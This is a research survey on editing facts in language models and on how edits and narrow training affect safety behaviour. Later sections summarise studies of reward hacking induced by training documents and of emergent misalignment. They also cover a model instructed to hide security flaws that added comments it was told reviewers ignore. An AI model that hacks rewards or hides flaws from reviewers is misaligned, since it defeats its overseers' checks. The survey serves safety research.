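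*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, cites Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neurons have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. It then measures how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed is about twenty times higher in the largest. So even if each neuron is easy to describe, a complete account of one prediction may get longer as models grow.

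Edits would interfere with one another even if every neuron were perfectly clean. A key is a list of neuron activations, so in the uncorrelated case, two keys overlap to the extent that the same neurons are active in both. Facts about two Russian writers might both activate a neuron for Russian literature, and an edit to one would affect the other through that neuron. Clean neurons would make the interference easier to explain, and might let a developer predict which facts an edit will disturb.

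A neuron doesn't correspond to an atomic sentence either. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, summarise earlier findings by Anthropic researchers that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, but that a model stores each fact across many neurons. A neuron is therefore more like a word, which can appear in many sentences. A neuron that detects harm could connect r with beliefs about nerve agents, just as the word "hurt" did. Shone and Dunlap also find that further training reuses functions neurons acquired in pretraining. They studied planted behaviours such as backdoors, but if ordinary safety training works similarly, refusal depends partly on neurons that also serve factual knowledge.

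Comparing neurons may still help developers inspect an update. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Such a model answers as if a contraction has succeeded, but its weights suggest that the belief is still there. A developer who wants to apply the postulates therefore has to decide whether to define K by the model's answers or by its weights.

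## Whether models change related facts and leave unrelated ones alone

An edited model can give the new answer when asked directly and still have changed too little or too much. It may leave facts that depend on the new one as they were, as the four-belief system would if it learned that compound C is harmful but kept the permission s. It may also alter unrelated facts, for example by forgetting who the mayor is.

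### How researchers score locality

The usual test of locality uses neighbouring prompts, which are about similar subjects that the edit should not affect. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, give the example of an edit that moves Watts Humphrey from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The neighbouring prompt is about where another employee of the Illinois institute works, and the model passes if it still gives Illinois a higher probability than Massachusetts. The test detects a shift towards only that one wrong answer, so a model that now places the colleague at Stanford passes as long as Illinois remains more probable than Massachusetts.

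Other tests compare the model's answer with a reference answer. Liu and colleagues tried this on an unedited Llama 3 8B with 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a standard set of factual questions. The model could answer about a third of them, but its answers to those matched the reference exactly only 0.5% of the time, since most answers can be worded in several ways. A more lenient method, teacher forcing, gives the model the correct answer piece by piece and checks whether it predicts each next piece. The model scored 40.6% on the questions it could answer and 37.6% on those it could not, so the score is a very weak measure of whether it can answer a question. A model can often predict the next piece from the previous ones alone, as when it follows "Massachusetts" with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

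Liu and colleagues propose comparing the edited model with the original instead. For each unrelated question, they measure how far the probabilities of the next token have moved, or check whether the most likely token is still the same. They made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in one batch with each of ten methods. Four of them show the range on edits from CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false facts:

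| Method | New facts accepted | Neighbouring prompts passed | Same most likely token as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| WISE | 18.0% | 83.4% | 97.7% |
| MEMIT | 97.4% | 87.7% | 76.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6% | 87.2% | 71.2% |
| PMET | 99.2% | 83.9% | 61.2% |

MEMIT extends ROME to many facts and several layers. It left the model's score on neighbouring prompts close to the unedited model's 89.3%, but the model's first choice of token changed on nearly a quarter of the questions. On ZsRE, the first choice changed on more than half of the questions, even though the teacher-forced score rose. AlphaEdit, despite its protection for existing facts, did slightly worse than MEMIT. WISE caused the least change because it mostly failed to insert the new facts.

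Like any measure based on outputs, the token comparison counts every change equally, even harmless changes in wording, and it covers only the first token. MEMIT's 76.8% is therefore not the share of facts that survived, but it shows that the neighbour score misses most of what an edit changes.

### Facts supplied as text

*AGM-Bench* tests the postulates on models that receive new information in a prompt. It gives 2,400 synthetic reasoning scenarios to seven models, including the early-2025 reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. All seven satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates but systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation, which the benchmark defines as the requirement that unrelated beliefs stay the same.

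Preservation in this sense requires more than AGM does. Trivial revision violates it but satisfies all eight AGM postulates, so a model could fail this part of the benchmark and still be a perfect AGM agent. Axiom P is a closer match. Violations of Inclusion are harder to excuse. If the input φ contradicts the model's beliefs K, then K+φ contains every sentence and Inclusion cannot fail. Taken literally, then, a model violates Inclusion only when the input is compatible with everything it believed and it draws a conclusion that does not follow from the input and its old beliefs together.

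The models did worse when they had to revise repeatedly. They kept information the scenario had retracted and gave up beliefs the new evidence did not affect. The reasoning models did better than ordinary chat models on a single revision but deteriorated faster over several.

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* isolates one such error in ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In its simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority, so the model chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority, but B is still the right choice because it has the highest score.

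This is contraction, which a belief base handles easily by removing one sentence and checking what follows from the rest. All ten models chose correctly at first. After the withdrawal, their average accuracy was 93.1% when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. Many dropped the conclusion when only one of the reasons for it was withdrawn. Some went further and treated B as disqualified, then picked the better of the other two. Logic problems showed a similar pattern, with accuracy on one set of 81.3% when the answer should change and 30.9% when it should stay the same. On a task about tracking events in short stories, however, results were slightly better when the answer should stay the same.

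A brief explanation before the answer raised the figure from 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling the five models tested to check the remaining evidence helped much less, adding an average of 3.2 percentage points across four tasks. Further training on such cases brought large gains on the same kind of task and modest, variable gains on others. The models seem to have learned something closer to a skill at particular problems than a general rule for revising beliefs.

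Small models also make the opposite error. *DeltaLogic* (2026) changes one premise of a reasoning problem and asks the question again. Some models kept the old answer, some defaulted to "uncertain", and others mostly revised correctly but occasionally changed an answer that should have stayed the same.

### Too little change in related facts

When developers edit weights, the consequences of a new fact are the harder part. Hase and colleagues built a test bed in which the right consequences are known exactly. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and made some properties depend on others. Where a person studied, for example, affects their likely occupation. They trained a small language model on these sentences from scratch and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model counts how often each statement occurs and calculates

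P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school),

where the sum runs over all schools. An edit that makes one school almost certain should therefore pull the person's likely occupation towards whatever is common among people who studied there.

One edit associated the writer Grace Stone Coates with San Salvador University. The Bayesian model's most probable occupation for her changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the language model's did not. In cases where a dependent answer should change, the language model gave the edited answer 100% of the time and the right dependent answer 1% of the time. Its accuracy on other subjects barely changed, falling from 91% to 90% on the same relation and staying at 98% on the dependent one. The edit did not carry over even to the sentence stating that the edited claim "is true".

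These edits left unrelated answers almost entirely unchanged, but the model could infer almost nothing from them. They would have scored very highly on a measure that rewarded only unchanged answers. The figures are a baseline from 2024, and the model had just 83 million parameters. Hase and colleagues suggest that a larger model might do better.

Results on larger models are better but still poor. The RippleEdits benchmark checks several kinds of consequences of an edit. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates them with an edit that changes who the musician Prince's sibling is. When asked for the profession of Prince's sibling, the edited model should give the new sibling's profession. It should also name the new sibling when asked who the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records is, since Prince founded the label. Its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same.

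*SUIT* (2025) reports how AlphaEdit and MEMIT scored on 100 single edits to facts about well-known subjects. On questions like the one about the sibling's profession, AlphaEdit scored 48% and MEMIT 26%. On logical consequences of the edit, they scored 21% and 19%, and both scored 0% on questions like the one about the record label. On other facts about the same subject, such as Prince's mother, AlphaEdit scored 60% and MEMIT 22%. So a single edit can fail to update facts that depend on it and also disturb facts that don't.

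A developer can help by naming the related facts. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) edits a fact together with the other facts in the same chain of reasoning that must change, and lists further facts to preserve. On 200 questions that needed two to four steps, its method beat the best alternative by 9.4%, and by 15.8% on the four-step questions. Like Delgrande and Peppas's declarations of irrelevance, this method gives the editing procedure information that neither the edited sentence nor the weights supply.

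Training on documents changes more of the related facts without needing a list of them. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then gave the model tasks that depended on the fact indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed these tests, even though the researchers gave AlphaEdit every claim in a long description of the false fact. Models trained on synthetic documents usually passed, except where the fact contradicted basic science or history. One model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

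The model also applied the fact to these tasks when it was supplied in a prompt, but abandoned it much more readily when challenged. Slocum and colleagues found that using varied documents was important to the training's success. That makes sense if the documents spell out connections that a one-sentence edit leaves the model to infer. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) likewise found that introducing new knowledge through stories always worked better than introducing it as isolated facts.

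### Too much change in unrelated facts

Training that teaches a model the consequences of a fact can also make that fact affect unrelated answers. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), a model that had learned a single text containing the colour "vermilion" began to give vermilion as the colour of polluted water. The less probable a keyword was under the model before training, the more it tended to spread in this way. Slocum and colleagues' models, trained on synthetic documents, also brought up the implanted fact in answer to unrelated questions until the researchers put a marker in front of each document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

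Training a model on a false fact can do damage that standard tests miss. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* asks models whether 24 real and 24 fictional things exist, including the invented Ondari River. Models trained on documents about one false fact lost much of their ability to tell the two groups apart, although their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within noise of the original model's. A single model trained on thousands of facts, each stated in its prompt, kept most of the ability. Nothing about the implanted facts implied that the Ondari River was real. Plausibly, training on thousands of confident documents about something false also taught the models that whatever a text mentions exists.

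Early reports of near-perfect results for direct edits were largely due to lenient scoring. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on questions that models had originally answered wrongly. Earlier tests had used teacher forcing and cut off the output at the length of the right answer, but Yang and colleagues let the model write its own answer and stop by itself. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name, which the old tests would have counted as correct. Average success on Llama 2 7B was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in conventional tests.

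These single edits changed few unrelated answers, but a sequence of edits changed many more. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, the methods had inserted about 10% of the new facts on average and kept 21.3% of the unrelated answers. GRACE, which stores its corrections outside the original weights, kept every unrelated answer but inserted only about 2% of the new facts, so a developer judging by locality alone would have chosen a method that rarely made the intended edit.

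Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, finds damage that tests of answers cannot detect at all. Anand made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5 7B, then took 174 facts that none of the edits had touched and showed the model passages that contradicted them. Some passages presented a genuine update, some a plain falsehood, and some a falsehood with a false claim to authority. For each passage, Anand measured

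M = log P(passage's answer) − log P(remembered answer).

A model that judges evidence well has a high M for passages it should believe and a low M for those it should reject. The gentlest editing method used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights. After the edit, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed at 62.75%, but the spread of M on plain falsehoods shrank by 36%. The error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2% in the quarter of decisions where the model was most confident. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% when the model answered from a mixture of correct, outdated and misleading documents.

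A random change of the same size to the weights had almost no effect on how well the model judged evidence. Even random damage severe enough to cut the MMLU score to 37% harmed this judgement less than the edits did. The gently edited model had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text, but Anand could not explain the loss of judgement by any general measure of damage.

In belief revision terms, the edits changed how the model would revise its beliefs about unedited facts. A test that compares answers before and after an update checks only the belief set, not the entrenchment ranking, no matter how many questions it includes.

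Anand also found that three of the five combinations of model and editing method fell to chance level on MMLU after 1,000 edits, while edit success stayed at 100% and the neighbour score looked normal. AlphaEdit on Qwen was one of the three. Anand had estimated the existing facts from a sample of 20,000 instead of the usual 100,000, which may have weakened AlphaEdit's protection, and Suresh and Hariharan found AlphaEdit stable on other models through 3,000 edits. The collapse is still evidence that a badly damaged model can get a good locality score.

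Newer methods can withstand more edits. *HiEdit* (2026) edits different layers for different facts. In its examples, Llama 3 8B still produces coherent output after 20,000 edits, and both old and recent edits hold. With earlier methods, the model often collapsed over the same sequence or lost its first edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores updates in a memory that the model uses when the input requires it, and reports that 5,000 edits largely preserved unrelated knowledge. That result relies on the specificity scores of CounterFact and ZsRE, so it is weaker evidence of locality than it appears. Long sequences of edits no longer have to ruin a model, but these results don't show whether the methods also preserve its judgement of evidence.

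### Reversing an edit

If an update is wrong, a developer will want to undo it. In *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026) made false edits to two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and then used the same method to edit each fact back. For example, one edit changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, and the next changed it back to French.

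This resembles a test of Recovery, which requires an agent that removes a belief and adds it back to regain everything it believed before. It is closer to a test of DP2, because the experiment replaces a belief instead of just removing it. "French" contradicts "English", so under DP2 the agent should end up as if it had learned only "French". The agent already believed "French" at the start, so all its original beliefs should return.

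Reversing the edits made the original answer more probable than the false one again in at least 98.9% of cases for every method. But Caddeo and colleagues conclude that reversing an edit does not completely undo it, because differences remained in answers to reworded questions, in neighbouring facts and in the prediction of ordinary text.

A high neighbour score after a reversal does not necessarily mean that the damage from the edit was repaired. With FT-L, which retrains one layer, GPT-J passed only 10.2% of neighbouring prompts after the edit but 99.3% after the reversal, while ROME and MEMIT left the same model at about 84%. The neighbours of Darrieux are other native speakers of French, so a second edit that pushed all of them towards French would also raise the score. That is probably what happened with FT-L, since the model got worse at predicting ordinary text after the reversal.

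In 4 of 1,000 cases, a single ROME edit ruined the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The same four facts caused this in both models. One of the edits made Istanbul a twin city of Chicago in place of Warsaw. Reversing the edit did not repair the model in any of the four cases, and in two it made the damage worse. MEMIT caused no such collapse.

### Losing edits through later training

Developers often train a model further after editing it. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, studied how this affects the edits across 254 configurations of models, editing methods and kinds of training. The later training used reasoning and trivia questions unrelated to the edited facts. Vacuity would require the model to keep those facts, because nothing in the later training contradicted them.

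Most configurations lost some of their edits after further training. For example, AlphaEdit had inserted 1,000 facts into Llama 2 with 93.2% success. Training with LoRA reduced this to 50.5%, and retraining all the weights reduced it to 24.4%. MEMIT's edits usually lasted better. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because they occupy directions that existing knowledge does not use, where later training can overwrite them freely. The constraint that protects old facts during an edit may therefore make the new fact easier to overwrite.

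The losses varied widely. Retraining all the weights reduced GPT-J's editing success on ZsRE by an average of 4.5%, and Llama 2's by 74%. In a few cases, later training made failed edits succeed. Training only the unedited layers also removed edits, so a developer cannot protect a new fact just by freezing the layers that store it. Whether an attacker's edit would survive further training is just as hard to predict. In the Llama 2 example, about half the edits survived training with LoRA.

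## What changing facts does to safety behaviour

Editing a model can make it lose a safety disposition as well as a fact. It might start helping people to hurt others, for example, and the usual tests of model editing would not detect this. Researchers who measure safety behaviour after an update sometimes find that it has changed. The change can have very different causes, only some of which are faults.

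### Three explanations for a changed disposition

Collateral damage is the simplest explanation. Suppose the four-belief system learns that A is not the mayor and then stops refusing requests to help hurt people. Who is mayor has no bearing on those requests, so the update most likely disturbed weights that refusal also depends on.

The new behaviour may instead be a reasonable response to the new fact. When the system learns that compound C is harmful and stops giving out instructions for it, its values have not changed.

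A model may also infer something about the speaker, because text carries information about its author as well as its subject. If a developer uses contemptuous answers to teach the system about the new mayor, the system may learn the contempt along with the name, and a contemptuous assistant may be less careful to avoid hurting people. The input then contains more than the sentence φ, just as Friedman and Halpern's trekker also learned about cable television in Nepal from a weather report.

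These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What the size of the change depends on | Where the change appears |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral damage | The number and size of the edits | Anywhere, in no consistent direction |
| Reasonable response | Whether the model believes the fact | Only where the fact is relevant |
| Inference about the speaker | Who would plausibly write the training text | On unrelated subjects, in a consistent direction |

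The remedy depends on why the behaviour changed. Gentler edits should reduce collateral damage, and rewriting the training text should prevent an unwanted inference about the speaker. A change that is a reasonable response to the new facts needs no remedy, and training it away would teach the model not to use its knowledge.

### Direct edits of ordinary facts

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran two safety tests on models from 2023 after up to 1,000 sequential edits. TruthfulQA uses 817 multiple-choice questions to test whether the model repeats popular misconceptions. In ToxiGen, the model has to decide whether each of 940 statements is hateful. The table compares some of the results with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, all as percentages.

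| Model and method | Edits | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 0 | 30.2 | 51.8 | 45.2 |
| with ROME | 50 | 25.0 | 49.6 | 27.0 |
| with ROME | 100 | 29.7 | 51.4 | 0.1 |
| with MEMIT | 50 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 46.8 |
| with MEMIT | 100 | 24.7 | 49.0 | 44.9 |
| with MEND | 1,000 | 29.5 | 50.6 | 47.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0 | 39.2 | 49.0 | 53.5 |
| with ROME | 20 | 38.7 | 47.4 | 53.1 |
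| with ROME | 50 | 26.4 | 45.0 | 41.2 |

The ToxiGen scores are almost worthless as evidence. Several ruined models scored either 43.33% or 56.67%. These figures add up to 100%, so the models were presumably classifying every statement the same way. The undamaged chat model scored 51.8%, so a model could lose all ability to recognise hate speech and still score higher.

TruthfulQA has a similar problem once a model stops working. After 100 ROME edits, Llama 2 could answer almost nothing on MMLU but nearly regained its original TruthfulQA score. Li and colleagues suggest the edits had disrupted the model's knowledge so badly that the score no longer meant much. The scoring method probably contributed. MMLU required the model to write an answer, while the safety tests compared the probabilities it assigned to fixed answers, and a model that writes gibberish still assigns those probabilities.

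The rows where the model still works are therefore the informative ones. With 20 or fewer edits by ROME or MEMIT, both models stayed within about a point of their original TruthfulQA scores, a difference too small to detect with 817 questions. Fifty ROME edits lowered Mistral's TruthfulQA score by about a third and its MMLU score by just under a quarter. The Llama figures for ROME are less reliable because the MMLU scores reported for the chat model are almost identical to those for the base model, which may be a copying error.

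MEMIT's results are the most worrying. After 100 edits, the Llama chat model had lost 5.5 points on TruthfulQA but only 0.3 on MMLU. The base version of Llama 2 lost 6 points on TruthfulQA and 1.6 on MMLU. Truthfulness can therefore decline noticeably while general ability barely changes, so a developer who checked only general ability would have approved the edited model.

MEND, an older method in which a second network produces the edits, made 1,000 changes with little effect on any of the scores. This is encouraging only if the changes installed the new facts, and Li and colleagues did not report whether they did.

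Collateral damage is the natural explanation for these losses, since they grew with the number of edits. But every edit came from CounterFact, so each one inserted a falsehood that contradicted the model's existing knowledge. After 100 such edits, the model may have become less truthful in general, which would also lower its TruthfulQA score. Making 100 true corrections with the same method would help separate the two explanations.

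Neither test includes a request for help with anything harmful, so the results are evidence about truthfulness but not about the equivalent of r, the rule against helping to hurt people.

### Edits to politicians' opinions

An edit may be more likely to affect values if its subject is political or moral. In *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) edited the facts that models store about American public figures' views on subjects such as taxes, guns and abortion. A typical edit recasts a politician who opposes a policy as a supporter of it. The researchers tried eight editing methods on Llama 3.1 8B and a newer Mistral 7B, making one edit at a time.

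After each edit, they asked about the same person's views on other issues and about other people's views on the same issue. An AI judge gave an answer 0 if it did not state the person's real opinion, 1 if it stated the opinion without sound evidence, and 2 if it gave consistent evidence as well. These are the average scores for Llama 3.1:

| | Same person, other issues | Other people, same issue |
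|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 1.73 | 1.74 |
| ROME | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| LoRA | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| ROME, with supporting evidence in the edit | 0.29 | 1.46 |

Since the lowest score above zero is 1, an average of 0.08 means at least 92% of answers no longer gave the person's real view. With LoRA, a single edit left at least 99% of answers about other people wrong or unusable.

Some change would be reasonable, because news that a politician has switched sides on gun control is weak evidence about their other opinions, and perhaps weaker evidence about an ally's. But it can't justify losing nearly all of them. Cao and colleagues attribute the spread to overfitting, in which the model learns the wording of the new answer too well and gives it in the wrong places. This collateral damage follows the form of the question, so it is more orderly than the word "damage" suggests.

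General ability hardly changed, though the researchers checked it only for edits that included supporting evidence. After editing with ROME, Llama 3.1 still solved 84.0% of a set of maths problems, and its scores on commonsense questions and fact-checking rose slightly. Yet the same edits wiped out most of its knowledge of the edited person's other views.

The experiment concerned opinions that the model attributes to other people, which is a separate matter from whether the model's own conduct changed. If the model loses a politician's position on taxes, that is a failure of factual locality, and it would be a safety problem only if refusals were equally easy to overwrite.

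### Training on new facts as answers

Further training changes more of the network than a direct edit, and it gives the model more text from which to infer what the speaker is like. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* reports a side effect on honesty. A model trained on new facts, with each fact's question reworded 20 times, hallucinated more afterwards. The researchers measured this by sampling ten answers to each of 20 unrelated test questions and having another model score each answer for hallucination from 0 to 100.

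No single fact explains this, but each training example shows the assistant confidently answering a question the model couldn't answer before. The model may learn from this format that the assistant answers whether or not it knows the answer.

The researchers tried to prevent the change by steering, which means adding a fixed direction to the network's activations. In preventative steering, they pushed the model towards the unwanted trait during training, so that the data put less pressure on the weights to move that way, and stopped pushing when training ended. Hallucination returned to its original level, and accuracy on the new facts fell only slightly. Steering the finished model away from hallucination also worked, but it substantially reduced both MMLU scores and accuracy on the new facts.

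So the model learned the facts and the bad habit from the same training examples, but the two were largely separable. That is encouraging for developers who want to add the facts without the habit, although they have to know which trait to guard against. Preventing hallucination this way gives no assurance about refusals.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained models on 200 dry economics questions with answers that leaned either left or right. Models trained on the right-leaning answers then expressed right-wing views on subjects far from economics, and those trained on the left-leaning answers moved the other way. The direction of the shift depended on the content of the data, which would not happen if training had only damaged the models at random.

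Graham and colleagues found the same effect with questions about music, where the answers expressed preferences such as liking country music. A model convinced by an argument for lower taxes may have some reason to reconsider welfare spending, but liking country music is no argument for any economic or social policy. Musical taste and political views do go together in the American text that models learn from, so a model that has learned to speak as a country music fan may adopt the fan's likely politics.

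The effect also appeared with data meant to resemble business data, including answers to finance questions, human resources replies and sales material for dietary supplements. Answers that leaned towards pseudoscience or science produced a similar spread. A company that updates a model's knowledge of its products might therefore change the model's outlook, even if the training data contains no political statements.

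*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a more gradual pattern. The researchers trained models on liberal and conservative conversations, then tested them on direct political questions, broader questions about their worldview and a practical task that measured gender bias. The resulting shift weakened as the tests moved further from the training subject, but it still affected behaviour on the practical task. Distance from the updated subject therefore offers some protection, but a model can still fail a test whose subject looks unrelated.

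In these studies, the training answers expressed views that many people hold. A more serious version of the effect, known as emergent misalignment, occurs when training on narrowly bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* looks for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It trains sparse autoencoders on the original models, then trains the models on harmful material, such as bad medical advice, and looks for features that have become more active. These include features for villains and gaslighting. The result partly replicates earlier work, which held that narrow training strengthens such persona features everywhere and that they cause the bad behaviour on other subjects.

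### When a fact looks like bad advice

Bad medical advice consists largely of factual claims, so a model could in principle treat it as new medical information. Suppose a training answer recommends treatment X, which the model believes is worse than treatment Y. Either the evidence about X has changed, or the speaker gives bad advice. If both explanations make the answer equally likely, the odds between them should stay what they were before the answer.

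If the model assigns a probability of 0.01 to the evidence having changed and 0.001 to the speaker being a bad adviser, the odds are 10 to 1 that X has become the better treatment, and the model should update its medical beliefs. If those beliefs are so firmly held that the model assigns a probability of only 0.00001 to the evidence having changed, the odds are 100 to 1 that the speaker is a bad adviser.

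The model believes that X is worse and that the assistant gives good advice, and the new answer is inconsistent with the two beliefs taken together. As with the input m→¬r, the model gives up the less entrenched belief. Training does not literally carry out this calculation, but the example shows how the same sentence could change a fact in one model and a disposition in another.

This creates a risk for legitimate updates. Medical trials sometimes overturn established practice, and the cancer comparisons in *MedKIT* are the kind of facts a developer would want to keep current. A model trained before a trial may treat the new recommendation as bad advice, as it would have been under the old practice. An answer that gives only the new recommendation contains no evidence that medicine has changed, rather than that the assistant gives bad advice. An answer that also reports the trial, its date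 and its result makes a change in medicine far more plausible, so it should do less to alter how the model represents the assistant.

### Evidence for the persona explanation

If the model infers something about the speaker, changing the information about the speaker in training should change how far a behaviour spreads. Two experiments on reward hacking support this. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score by a method that defeats the purpose of the task.

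*Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes researchers whose models learned to reward hack during training and then became misaligned more broadly. Adding one line to the training instructions, telling the model that hacking was acceptable, prevented the broader change. The researchers hypothesise that models learn from their original training text that hacking and misalignment go together, and that hacking is no longer a sign of bad character when the instructions permit it. The result is good evidence about the cause, because if learning to hack were enough to produce broader misalignment, permitting it should not have prevented the misalignment. The page's commentator objects that a fix which depends on the wording of a prompt is no fix, which may be true of its reliability.

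The other experiment varies the persona. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) starts from the idea that training under a particular prompt, such as one that makes the model a "Playful Mentor", affects the model's default behaviour more if the prompted persona is already similar to the default one. To test this, the researchers first trained the model to respond to 8,000 pieces of ordinary web text under the special prompt exactly as it would under its default one. This brought the two personas closer without teaching any of the behaviours under test. They then trained the model in a target behaviour under the special prompt and compared it with a model trained in the same way but without the first stage.

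The narrowness measure is high when the behaviour appears mostly under the prompt used in training. Bringing the personas together reduced narrowness in all nine conditions. For reward hacking, it fell from 18.5 points to −0.1 with the Playful Mentor and from 34.6 to 2.0 with a persona called the Competitor, so the behaviour was no longer confined to the role in which the model learned it.

This makes it difficult for developers to choose a voice for the training text in a knowledge update. Using the assistant's usual voice should help a new fact reach its ordinary answers, but should also help any unwanted manner or attitude in the text reach them. Using a more distant persona would limit the spread of the attitude, and perhaps of the fact as well. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* also moved the Playful Mentor towards other personas, and the effect on spread varied between behaviours, so closeness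 to the default persona does not fully determine how far a behaviour spreads.

Narrow training, in which a model sees thousands of examples on one subject, may also exaggerate these effects. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* shows that such training biases a model's activations so strongly that researchers can work out from them what the training was about. The paper therefore advises caution in treating these models as stand-ins for ones that receive the same material as a small part of ordinary training.

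### Documents about the world

Synthetic document finetuning is usually the broadest of these interventions. One advantage it has over training on answers is that the assistant is not the speaker, so a news article about compound C shows how journalists write and need not imply anything about how the assistant behaves.

Slocum and colleagues found that the model believed an implanted fact about equally whether the documents cited real and respected institutions, invented ones, or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat. Conversations between a user and an assistant worked as well as documents when the model learned from both sides of the conversation, and less well when it learned only from the assistant's replies. Since conversations have the assistant state the fact, the persona experiments suggest using documents where either would work.

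Slocum and colleagues test how deeply a model believes facts. They say their work does not cover normative beliefs, meaning beliefs about what one ought to do. A deeply believed fact could still either disturb safety behaviour or leave it unchanged.

In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) measured safety after changing a model's knowledge. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents meant to replace what it knew about four dangerous subjects, including how to make the poison ricin, with false information that would be useless to an attacker. The trained models still refused at first when someone asked directly for help with one of these subjects. Their general abilities stayed about the same, and their scores on college chemistry did not fall.

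On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the safety score dropped from 0.96 to 0.90. Wang and colleagues describe the models as slightly more harmful, but elsewhere say that the safety profile was roughly the same. If the score is the share of requests the models handled safely, the failure rate rose from 4% to 10%, making it two and a half times as high. An increase of that size matters much more in a product with millions of users than in an experiment.

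Three explanations could account for the drop in refusals. Any training on so many documents may weaken refusal a little. A model that believes the false instructions may have less reason to refuse, if what they describe is harmless. Or the model may have learned that discussing dangerous subjects openly is normal, because the documents do so. The comparison with the original model cannot separate these explanations. Training a second model on the same number of documents about baking would show how much of the drop came from the training alone.

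In another experiment in the same work, a new belief changed a model's behaviour but not its goal. Wang and colleagues instructed a model to hide security flaws in the code it wrote. They also trained it on documents stating that human reviewers always ignore code below a certain kind of comment. The model then sometimes added such comments to its code, which would make the flaws easier for an informed developer to find. It still recognised the claim as false when it saw the true and false versions side by side, so the belief did not need to be deep to affect its behaviour. Stating the claim in the prompt had the same effect.

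The case is also a warning, because a factual update can make a badly motivated model more dangerous simply by telling it something useful.

### Documents about the model itself

Learning a fact about the assistant itself is very hard to separate from acquiring a disposition. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two sets of synthetic documents, one describing Claude as often reward hacking and the other describing it as always trying to do what the user wants and never reward hacking. Neither set contains an example of reward hacking, and both use words related to the subject about equally often, so any difference between the models trained on them should come from what the documents claim.

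The researchers trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, before any training as an assistant. They then gave the models tasks that tempted them to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known problems. The table shows the results for the two most capable models. "Reward-seeking reasoning" means the model's private notes discussed how to maximise its reward.

| | Original model | After documents saying Claude reward hacks | After documents saying it never does |
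|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, XL model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking, Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reward-seeking reasoning, XL model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reward-seeking reasoning, Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The two sets had opposite effects, so general damage can't be the main explanation, although training on either set also reduced the models' abilities somewhat. The smaller models were less consistent. One did not reward hack more after the first set, and another, which struggled to stay on task anyway, did not reward hack less after the second.

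This is the plainest form of inference about the speaker. A model that predicts what Claude will write, and has read that Claude reward hacks, should predict more reward hacking. There is nothing wrong with that as factual learning. But the model's prediction of Claude is also what Claude does, so learning the false statement makes it true. The documents changed the model's behaviour without arguing that reward hacking is good.

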